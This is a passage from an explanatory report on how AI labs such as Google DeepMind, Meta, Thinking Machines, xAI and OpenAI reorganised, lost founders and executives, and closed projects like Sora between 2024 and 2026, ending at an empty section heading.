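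DeepMind's range of projects also stretched its resources. Two of Cai's sources blamed limited compute and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders for leaving areas such as coding short of resources. Google's cloud managers expected Kavukcuoglu to ease their disputes with DeepMind over chips. Google's quarterly revenue had just reached $120 billion, but it still had too few processors for everyone, and its spending on equipment had pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time since its 2004 listing, Albergotti reported.

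Google's models recovered quickly. In late October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index, although only selected users could then try it. Google had already begun training Gemini 4 by August, so the ranking does not show that the reshuffle worked. It is also unclear what happened to research outside Gemini. Some staff who reported to leaders such as Dean and Vinyals had been unusually free to pursue such research, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to their projects.

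### Meta's Llama 4 disappoints

Meta changed direction more abruptly, after a single disappointing release. From 2023 it had been the best-known American advocate of open release, which means publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) so that others can download, run and modify the model. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that this would help Meta as well as outside developers, because the company did not depend on selling access to its models.

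On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, with 288 billion active at a time. Meta said Behemoth beat leading competitors on several science and mathematics tests.

Developers were less impressed with the models they could use. Meta had submitted an experimental version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. It ranked second, but the version Meta released ranked far lower. Meta denied training the models on test questions. Fortune found Meta's safety documentation for the models about as brief as Google's first document on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

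Meta repeatedly postponed Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release. By July, according to The New York Times, staff had stopped running new tests on it, and leaders of Meta's new AI division had discussed abandoning it for a closed model. Meta said at the time that its position on open release had not changed. It never released Behemoth, and effectively ended the project without announcing it. Some of the work survived in Scout and Maverick, which Meta had used Behemoth to help train.

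### Zuckerberg buys a new team

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which brought together the company's AI research and product teams. Its stated aim was "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg made the change because he had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4.

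Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that these sums were not simple signing bonuses and that only a few senior people could expect them. According to Fortune, Amodei said that his employees were refusing $100 million offers and that he was not matching salaries to retain staff.

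Altman and Amodei both benefited from describing enormous offers that loyal employees had turned down, so the figure is less reliable than the price of the Scale stake, which the companies disclosed. But offers of that size could have been rational for Meta. It reported about $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, mostly on data centres and other equipment. Fifty packages of $100 million would have cost $5 billion, or about 7% of that, and could have paid for themselves if the new researchers made slightly better use of its processors.

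The recruits still had to work with people who had been at Meta for years and earned far less. In August Wang split the division into four groups, for the main models, long-term research, products and infrastructure. The most prominent recruits joined the main models group, called TBD Lab.

### The decline of FAIR and LeCun's exit

The long-term research group was FAIR, which LeCun had founded in 2013. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. FAIR published widely and created PyTorch, software that much of the AI industry uses to train models. Its researchers also built the first Llama model, released in February 2023.

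Llama's success made FAIR less important to Meta. In 2023 the company set up a separate generative AI group, which took over the later Llama models, and many FAIR researchers moved or left. By May 2025, 11 of the 14 researchers named on the first Llama paper had left Meta, according to Business Insider. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, left that month. Some former employees had already described the group as dying slowly, although LeCun called its return to long-term research a new beginning.

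In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs, including some at FAIR and in the product and infrastructure groups, but none from TBD Lab. CNBC reported that just under 3,000 people remained, so the division lost about a sixth of its staff. Meta's decision to spare TBD Lab, the division's newest and most expensive group, is better evidence of its priorities than Wang's memo, which said that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make a decision. That could be true of the whole division, so it does not explain why TBD Lab lost nobody.

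LeCun announced in November that he would leave at the end of the year to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. He wanted to build "world models", which learn from video and other data how the physical world behaves. He had argued for years that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence. In a friendly public farewell, he said Meta would be a partner of the new company. But in a Financial Times interview in January 2026, he called Wang inexperienced in research and said Meta's new recruits were committed to language models.

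LeCun's technical disagreement long predated the reorganisation, so he did not invent it as an excuse for leaving. But until 2025 he had been able to pursue his own ideas at Meta, and the new structure made that harder. FAIR had lost most of its influence over Meta's main models before he left, so his exit cannot have caused its decline. He had given up managing the group in 2018 and, like Hassabis in 2026, had less power in the daily running of the company than his public profile suggested. Meta deprived FAIR of resources and absorbed part of its work, but did not formally close it when he left.

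### From Llama to Muse

Meta began to qualify its support for open release before it had a replacement for Llama. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. In April 2026 the company introduced Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, without publishing its weights, but said it hoped to release later versions openly.

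Safety is a reasonable argument for keeping a powerful model closed, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. But Meta also had a stronger commercial reason than in 2024, because it was spending far more on each generation of models and competitors could study and reuse anything it released. DeepMind had the same reason for its publication rules. Meta changed its policy while it was replacing Llama's leaders and trying to catch up, so its stated concern about safety is hard to separate from its wish to keep an advantage.

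Meta's spending rebuilt its main programme within about a year, and the new team produced competitive models, though not the best ones. In August 2026 Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Meta had a stronger model than any Google had released. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October. It scored 44 points on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

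## 2024–2026: New labs that lost their founders

Meta could replace most of the people behind Llama because it kept its processors, its data and the profits of its advertising business. A young lab, by contrast, may have a few dozen employees, no product, and a valuation that depends mostly on investors' faith in its founders. If several of them leave, the lab can lose both the knowledge it needs to train its next model and its best argument for raising the money to do so.

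### Licence-and-hire deals

In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each took on the leaders of an AI start-up without buying the company. In these licence-and-hire deals, the large company hires the founders and the colleagues it wants, and pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The start-up passes much of the fee to its investors and continues under new managers. The large company gets the team within days because it does not wait for merger approval. Britain's competition authority later decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but allowed it.

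The companies disclosed few of the terms, so the sums below come from press reports at the time.

| | Inflection and Microsoft | Adept and Amazon | Character.AI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Who moved | Co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, with most of about 70 staff | Chief executive David Luan, other co-founders and part of the team | Co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with about 30 of 130 staff |
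| Reported payment | $650 million | $330 million | $2.7 billion |
| What investors received | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money | Roughly their money back | About 2.5 times the company's 2023 valuation |

Google's payment comes to about $90 million for each person who moved, although it also covered the licence and the investors' shares.

All three start-ups stopped trying to build leading general-purpose models. Inflection had released its latest, Inflection-2.5, twelve days before the deal. It then turned to chatbots for businesses, and its new chief executive, Sean White, said later that year that it was no longer competing to build the next generation of models. Adept had been developing models that operate office software, and said it would rely on those it already had. Character.AI kept its chatbot service but stopped training models from scratch and adapted other companies' models instead.

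Some of the work continued inside the larger companies. In 2025, Luan's new group at Amazon released Nova Act, a model that operates a web browser. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini. Amazon therefore continued part of Adept's programme, whereas studies of other industries have found that some buyers drop the projects they acquire.

The founders' exits ended these programmes, but the cost of training had already put them in doubt. Adept said its original plan would have required it to devote much of its attention to fundraising. If its founders had stayed, the company might have run out of money a year later, so a lack of money could explain both their departure and the end of the models.

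### Five departures from Thinking Machines

Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI. In July 2025 the lab raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion in Silicon Valley's largest first funding round, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta later that year.

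On 14 January 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that OpenAI had rehired three members of Thinking Machines Lab's founding team: Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and the researchers Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Reports the next day said that Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell were also leaving, Guy for OpenAI. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* reported that the chief scientist, John Schulman, was the only main founder left besides Murati.

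The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati wrote publicly only that Thinking Machines had "parted ways" with him and that Soumith Chintala would replace him. The technology publication Core Memory reported that she had told staff she dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's employees that Zoph had informed Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, that Murati had fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. She also said the hiring had been in progress for several weeks. The accounts are compatible on the sequence of events, since Murati could have dismissed Zoph when he was about to resign. They differ on her reason, and neither company has published evidence that would settle it.

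Money was probably the main reason the group as a whole left. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines' staff told Kahn and Goldman that the exits had "more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Thinking Machines' shares might one day be worth a fortune, but OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing stock-market listings, and staff at Google and Meta could sometimes sell their shares within months.

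Departures can also make a start-up's shares less attractive to the employees who remain. Suppose a researcher owns 0.5% of a start-up valued at $12 billion, a stake worth $60 million on paper. An established lab offers her $20 million in shares that she expects to sell soon. If she thinks the start-up has a 40% chance of keeping its value and will otherwise be worth nothing, her stake is worth $24 million to her, and she stays. Then three senior colleagues leave, and she lowers her estimate to 25%. Her stake is now worth $15 million to her, so she takes the offer, and her departure makes the start-up less likely to keep its value for those who remain.

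The evidence about compute is weaker. Kahn and Goldman suggested that new labs might struggle to get enough processors because the chipmaker Nvidia gives priority to the largest buyers. However, a lab without customers can devote nearly all its processors to research. OpenAI's managers had refused the Superalignment team the compute it wanted, but no one has reported that Thinking Machines did the same to any of the five people.

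An unclear product plan had also frustrated some staff, although the former researcher said the company had since resolved this. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz joined Simo's side of OpenAI instead of its research division, which suggests they wanted to work on products. The former researcher also thought Simo might have wanted to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. Zoph was OpenAI's head of enterprise AI sales when he left after five months, according to *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (Field, 2026).

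### Safe Superintelligence and the recovery of Thinking Machines

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), lost one of its three co-founders in June 2025, when Daniel Gross left for Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive, and the third co-founder, Daniel Levy, became president. The two remaining founders had worked together at OpenAI, while Gross had led AI projects at Apple.

SSI has kept raising money without a product. By July 2026 it had raised $7 billion, and the Chinese technology site 智东西 counted 33 people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn (*Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注*, 2026), which works out to more than $200 million each. The same month, Nvidia bought a substantial stake, which SSI said would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In August, Globes reported that a first product might be close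 (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). Sutskever had earlier said that SSI might release nothing until it found a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable.

Thinking Machines has continued its programme too. On 15 July 2026, six months after the January departures, it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) explains that the company published the weights so that others could adapt the model. Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) says the company acknowledged that Inkling was not the best model available and presented it as a base for businesses to train further. A smaller successor, Inkling 2 Mini, followed in November.

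Investors also remained interested in the company. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported discussions at a valuation of at least $40 billion, more than three times the 2025 figure. Bloomberg reported that the company had been discussing $50 billion before the departures. The difference might reflect the loss of Zoph and his colleagues, but valuations under discussion often change before a deal.

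Thinking Machines kept Murati, Schulman and enough engineers to train a large model, while Inflection lost its chief executive, its chief scientist and most of its staff at once. The number of experienced people who remain and the money left for processors therefore seem to matter more than the departure of a famous co-founder.

### How xAI lost 11 co-founders

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 researchers and engineers, most of them from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All 11 had left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

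| Co-founder | Role or background | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024, to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Former Google engineer | February 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025, to start a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | Former Microsoft researcher | January 2026, for health reasons |
| Tony Wu | Head of the reasoning team | 9 February 2026 |
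| Jimmy Ba | Head of research and safety | 10 February 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | Head of the Macrohard project | By mid-March 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Researcher | By mid-March 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | Head of image generation | 12 March 2026 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Head of pre-training | March 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" | 27 March 2026 |

Three of the 11 left before 2026, and the other eight left within three months. The Next Web dates Wu's announcement a day later than *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) does. *X-odus* reports that at least six other researchers also left in those weeks. Over the previous year, xAI had also lost its general counsel, its chief financial officer and its head of product engineering.

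Most of the exits came after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February. The all-share deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Musk said the purpose was to build data centres in orbit. Sceptics thought the real reason was that xAI needed huge sums for chips and electricity, which SpaceX could help provide. xAI had already merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025.

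The merger cannot explain the first four departures, and Nolan found the reasons for the later ones unclear. She cited reports of tension over technical demands and the pace of product development. Ba reportedly resigned amid pressure to improve the performance of xAI's models. According to the Financial Times, Musk was also frustrated that users spent too little time with the company's "companion" chatbots. The co-founders may therefore have left partly because the products were disappointing.

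Musk presented the exits as part of his own plan. He told staff in February that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that on 12 March, the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was starting again from scratch. He may have pushed some of the founders out to change direction, or they may have left against his wishes and given him no choice but to rebuild. In the same week he apologised to good candidates whom xAI had rejected and said he was going through old applications, which suggests that he had not prepared enough replacements.

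The Next Web concluded that xAI's problems were organisational, since it had plenty of money and one of the world's largest computing clusters. That is plausible, but the article relied largely on the departures and Musk's reputation as a manager, and few of the founders have explained publicly why they left. Musk remained in charge throughout, while xAI's research leadership turned over almost completely.

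### A paused project and a new coding team

Macrohard was xAI's attempt to build an AI agent that could do any office worker's job. xAI reportedly paused it in March as Pohlen left, only weeks after he became its leader. In *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed the pause to the loss of talent. The timing suggests a connection, but Pohlen may instead have resigned because he knew Musk was about to stop the project.

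Musk admitted in March that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. xAI hired two employees of Cursor, a start-up with a successful AI coding tool. SpaceX later agreed to buy the whole company instead of waiting for xAI's rebuilt team to catch up. The price, $60 billion, was about twice Cursor's valuation the previous November.

SpaceX also took over management of the lab, which now operates as SpaceXAI. In May 2026, The Information listed Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX senior vice-president, as the head of xAI. The lab's finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, had left in April. The lab kept its main Grok models through these changes. Their next versions were aimed at coding and work by AI agents, so they served some of Macrohard's purpose, whether or not that project continued.

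### Grok after the founders

The first new model, Grok 4.3, came out on 30 April, about a month after the last co-founder left. It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, four points more than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *xAI has launched Grok 4.3*, 2026). A large model takes months to develop, so the co-founders had probably done much of the work on it.

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor and released it on 8 July. It scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, placing fourth. *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports a 16-point improvement over Grok 4.3 on the same scale. Comparing 54 with earlier published scores suggests almost no progress because Artificial Analysis had changed its index in the meantime.

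Grok 4.6 brought the company close to the leading labs in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 points, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 62 for Claude Fable 5. It also cost far less to use than those models. A portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) still doubted that SpaceX had caught up, and the leading labs were holding back stronger systems. A new team had nevertheless produced a competitive model with SpaceX's money and Cursor's help, although The Next Web had written in March that no amount of capital could rebuild xAI's research culture without the people who created it. The last of those people had left less than five months before Grok 4.6 came out.

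Musk then predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". *马斯克放话* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that by 14 September he rated it about equal to Claude Opus 5.0, but not 5.1, and said that its handling of images and other non-text material needed repair. SpaceXAI released it a week later. The company's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that it scored 46.3% on a test of long coding tasks, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41.7% but behind Fable 5.1's 51.8%. It beat both models on legal work but trailed both on clinical reasoning.

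Grok 4.8 is much larger, with 2.5 trillion parameters. In September Musk expected its training to finish within days, but on 10 November he said that it had only just moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning. He said the same day that it was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a "masterpiece". He predicted that the later Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Schock noted in *Grok 4.8* (2026) that the model had still not been released on 6 December.

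Musk had a commercial reason to praise his own model, so his low ranking of it is more believable than his August prediction. But the model was unfinished when he ranked it, and he said its test scores were still improving.

### Other explanations for the lag

The timing of the founders' departures does not fit well with the idea that xAI fell behind because it lost their expertise. xAI's coding tools were already uncompetitive while several founders were still there, and Grok came closer to its rivals in the months after they had all left. Lost expertise might take longer than that to affect a model, but then the founders' earlier work would also deserve some of the credit for Grok 4.5 and 4.6.

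Musk gave a technical reason for the delay to Grok 4.8. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), he said that engineers had replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used software packages for training and running models, with the company's own programs in C and C++. They had also extensively revised the examples used to fine-tune the model. Such a rewrite can slow even a lab with a stable team. However, the departures could still have contributed indirectly, because new engineers may be more willing to discard software when the people who knew it best have left.

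Compute may also have been a factor. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on the same computing capacity it was leasing to Anthropic and Google, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the company might eventually have to choose between its own models and the leasing income. No public figures show whether Grok 4.8 received less compute as a result.

A ranking also depends on what rivals do. Grok 4.8 could be a large improvement and still trail Opus 5.5 because Anthropic improved faster. Google DeepMind's next flagship model was also months late by August of the same year, although Hassabis had led the lab without interruption since its founding.

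Within about six months, xAI changed its owner, managers, research leaders and coding team, and began to replace its core software. Comparing teams that kept their founders with teams that lost them might have separated the effects of these changes, but by April Musk was the only founder left.

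## December 2025–November 2026: OpenAI closes projects and replaces executives

xAI lost almost all its research leaders within months. At OpenAI, Altman and Brockman stayed throughout 2026, but the company closed or merged several projects and lost most of the executives who ran its business. These changes began with a decision at the end of 2025 to concentrate on ChatGPT.

### The code red memo

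On 1 December 2025 Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red". He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and asked staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). PPC Land reported that the delayed products included health and shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse.

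Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier. Gemini had 650 million monthly users and ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). ChatGPT's lead was larger than these numbers suggest, because monthly counts include people who use an app less than once a week. But Gemini had gained 200 million users since July, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025, *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*).

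Anthropic was the stronger competitor for business customers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of that market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputed the estimate, noting that Menlo had invested in Anthropic, and said that more than a million businesses used its tools. Menlo's investment is a good reason to doubt the exact percentages, but OpenAI's number of business users does not refute them, because a company can add customers while losing market share.

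Kahn and colleagues also mentioned rumours that many of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced models no better than earlier ones. Google credited Gemini 3's success partly to better pre-training, so if the rumours were true, OpenAI had a technical problem as well as a commercial one.

OpenAI planned to end the code red after eight weeks. In mid-December it released GPT-5.2, which put the company back in first place on many tests. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the model had been in development for months and that the extra resources had helped with the launch. The model's success is therefore weak evidence that the emergency measures worked.

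The delays in the memo also gave little indication of which projects OpenAI would abandon. The memo delayed advertising and agents, but in 2026 the company started selling advertisements and made agents a priority. Sora and OpenAI for Science, which OpenAI later closed or broke up, were not on the reported list of delays.

### Less compute for other research

A Financial Times investigation, which The Irish Times republished in early 2026, found that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers in other fields often received no compute, or too little to test their ideas. A former senior employee said that OpenAI was willing in theory to support such research, but that the people doing it felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

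Jerry Tworek, the research leader whose requests for compute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, had wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. The economist Tom Cunningham, who had left in 2025, had instead complained in a farewell message, quoted by TechBriefly, of a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as "an informal promotional entity" for OpenAI.

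Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said basic research remained central and pointed to hundreds of projects on questions "beyond any single product". He also argued that releasing products improved research by giving scientists faster feedback. He named an automated researcher as the long-term goal.

Coding tools and business products also needed processors. Jin and Toonkel (2026) reported in *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* that by March OpenAI was weeks from finishing a model code-named Spud and wanted to free computing capacity for the products that would use the model. Anthropic's Claude Code had already won over many software engineers. OpenAI began building a "superapp" to combine ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and web browsing.

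### The end of Sora

Sora generated short videos from written descriptions. OpenAI previewed it in February 2024, released it that December and launched a separate app in September 2025. The app topped Apple's download chart within a week, and Altman compared its launch to ChatGPT's. But according to the data company Similarweb, the app's users peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000.

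OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that the app would close on 26 April and that developers would lose access on 24 September. OpenAI had first planned to keep selling video generation through ChatGPT, and its researchers were about to train a new model for that purpose, but the company cancelled the training run after calculating the cost.

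The best-known figure for Sora's cost, $1 million a day, comes from one unnamed person, who told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was "losing roughly a million dollars a day". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) reported the number as operating costs, and Quartz, citing TechCrunch, reported it as spending on computing. The difference between the loss and the cost is small if Sora's lifetime revenue was only $1.4–2.1 million, the estimate in Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*. It would be larger if Sora were credited with part of the income from ChatGPT subscriptions that included it.

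Forbes had earlier estimated a cost of $15 million a day. It used an analyst's estimate of about $1.30 for a ten-second video and assumed that a quarter of the 4.5 million people who had downloaded the app made ten videos a day, or about 11.3 million videos (Dataconomy, 2025). But many people download an app and stop using it. With Similarweb's peak of a million users, the same assumptions give about $3.3 million a day. At $1.30 each, $1 million would pay for about 770,000 videos, or one or two a day for each of the 500,000 remaining users. The figure of $1 million a day is therefore plausible for early 2026, although it comes from a single anonymous source.

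A loss of $1 million a day is about $365 million a year, or roughly 1% of OpenAI's reported costs in 2025, so ending it would hardly have changed the company's finances. The processors were harder to replace than the money, and an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was assigning them to work that would create "the most long-term economic value". OpenAI could have justified the closure even without pressure from Anthropic, because users were losing interest and demand for its coding products gave it a better use for the processors.

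Accounts of Sora's compute seem to conflict. The Financial Times' sources said the Sora team felt short of resources. Jin and Toonkel reported that other researchers, who could see each group's allocation on an internal dashboard, were surprised by how much the team received. Video models need far more compute than language models, so the team could have received a large share of OpenAI's processors and still had too few for its plans. The two accounts may also describe different months.

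OpenAI also lost Disney as a partner when it closed Sora. In December 2025, Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, become a major customer and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but it never made the investment. OpenAI was testing a business version of Sora for companies like Disney when it ended the product, and many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before the announcement.

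OpenAI closed the Sora product but kept some of the research, and Altman moved the team to longer-term work, including world simulation for robotics. Zaremba had foreseen this use for video models after he disbanded OpenAI's first robotics team.

Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, left in April, after OpenAI announced the closure, so his departure did not cause it. In 2025, OpenAI had given him a raise to stop him from joining Meta and then expanded his role. In his farewell, he argued that research like Sora's had to be insulated from a company's main product.

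### What happened to OpenAI for Science

Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer of OpenAI, founded OpenAI for Science to speed up scientific research with AI. He and Peebles announced their departures on the same day, as OpenAI was launching the science group's model GPT-Rosalind. A spokesperson told Quartz that the group's work would move into the teams responsible for models, products and infrastructure. Prism, the group's research tool for scientists, was to become part of the Codex team.

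OpenAI continued to produce scientific results. On 26 October 2026 it released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Kagan-Kans (November 2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reported that a committee of five outside experts had accepted it.

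In November OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described new proteins designed by the company's general-purpose models. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News (November 2026) reported that about 11% of the designs bound to their targets. In August, Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* that OpenAI had promoted Joy Jiao to head of life sciences under Brockman.

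OpenAI therefore ended the separate science group but continued its scientific work. Both results also support the decision to put so much compute into general models, since one of those models could do work that had usually required a specialised system. The results do not show how many of Weil's former staff still work on science, or which of their projects OpenAI dropped. They also do not show whether Tworek was wrong about continual learning, because OpenAI did not give him the compute to test it.

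### Who left, and why

The main departures outside safety between April and September 2026 are listed below.

| Date in 2026 | Executive | Role | Known reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kate Rouch | Chief marketing officer | Illness |
| April | Kevin Weil | Head of OpenAI for Science | Reorganisation, as OpenAI broke up his group |
| April | Bill Peebles | Head of Sora | Reorganisation, after OpenAI closed Sora |
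| April | Srinivas Narayanan | Technology chief for business applications | Unexplained |
| July, after leave from April | Fidji Simo | Head of products and business | Illness |
| August | Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer until April, then special projects | Reorganisation, then left to start something new |
| 13 August (reported) | Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Dismissal, according to The Information |
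| August | Chris Malone | Head of data centres | Unexplained |

Simo's departure affected the company's structure most, because two-thirds of the organisation had reported to her. In April she began a medical leave that she expected to last several weeks, and in May OpenAI still expected her back. She later became an adviser. AI Productivity's *OpenAI Loses Three Top Executives in a Single Day* reported that her illness was a relapse of a condition she had disclosed when she joined in 2025, so there is little reason to think it was a cover for a dispute.

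Dresser left after eight months in the job. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reported that Brockman had called her to say that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that she was leaving to pursue other opportunities, and Brockman had publicly praised her work. Dali Rajic, the president of the Google-owned security company Wiz, replaced her. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, kept her job.

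Lightcap had worked at OpenAI for eight years. In April he stepped down as chief operating officer to take a special-projects role reporting to Altman, and Dresser took over some of his duties. Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, reported his departure on 11 August. Lightcap said he wanted to start something new, which is consistent with two explanations: he may have outgrown the company, or the special-projects role may have been the first step in easing him out.

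Malone's departure is harder to explain, because he ran data centre construction at a company that needed more data centres. OpenAI gave no reason. Сизов (2026), in *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, says that Malone once reported directly to Brockman, but that a reorganisation put the vice-president Sachin Katti in charge of infrastructure. Dropping a level might well have led Malone to resign.

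Malone's work was also changing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*, OpenAI was reviving plans to lease whole data centres from other companies and had put other people in charge of those plans. Leasing provides capacity sooner and requires less of the construction experience OpenAI had hired him for. Three other computing executives had left earlier in the year, and OpenAI had paused its British data-centre project, Stargate UK. Reports linked the pause to high energy costs and regulatory concerns, though OpenAI said it was still exploring the project.

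Counts of the departures vary. Business Insider found 13 senior exits in 2026 by 21 August, and TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* counted Malone as the fourteenth. The Next Web counted seven people who had left or been replaced since April. Outlook Business reported that Brockman said the turnover was not unusual and drew attention because OpenAI was so visible. The totals don't show whether the turnover was unusual, because nobody has published the number of senior posts at OpenAI or a comparable rate for other companies.

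### Brockman takes charge of daily operations

Brockman gave up most of his management duties when Altman became chief executive in 2019, according to Сизов. In May 2022 OpenAI made him president, a new role that combined company strategy with his own programming, and said he was concentrating on training its main AI systems (OpenAI, 2022). He took a short sabbatical in 2024.

Greg Brockman's responsibilities grew quickly in 2026. He already oversaw AI infrastructure, and in April he temporarily took charge of products because Simo was ill. On 15 May OpenAI made him the permanent head of product strategy, according to Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026), which cited Wired. After Simo stepped down, he took over many of her remaining duties, while others went to Friar and the strategy chief, Jason Kwon. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus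 has one big winner* lists his responsibilities by late August as ChatGPT, Codex, business products, advertising and core infrastructure.

Hayden Field, who reported the story for The Verge, did not think that Brockman had followed "this master plan of amassing power". The order of events supports her. Brockman gained control of products because Simo was ill and Altman wanted to spend his time on research and long-term plans. Altman also had reason to trust Brockman, who had resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023. By August, however, Brockman was using the authority he had gained from the earlier departures to replace people, including Dresser.

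Putting Brockman alone in charge could help OpenAI make decisions that separate executives had blocked or delayed. It also makes him responsible for both the supply of processors and many of the products that compete with research for them. The Verge reported that research and product teams had each complained of getting too little compute. Brockman has long experience training large models, so he may understand the researchers' case better than a sales executive would. But he also has to meet revenue targets, which give him a reason to favour products.

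### Weak leaders, exhaustion or the coming listing

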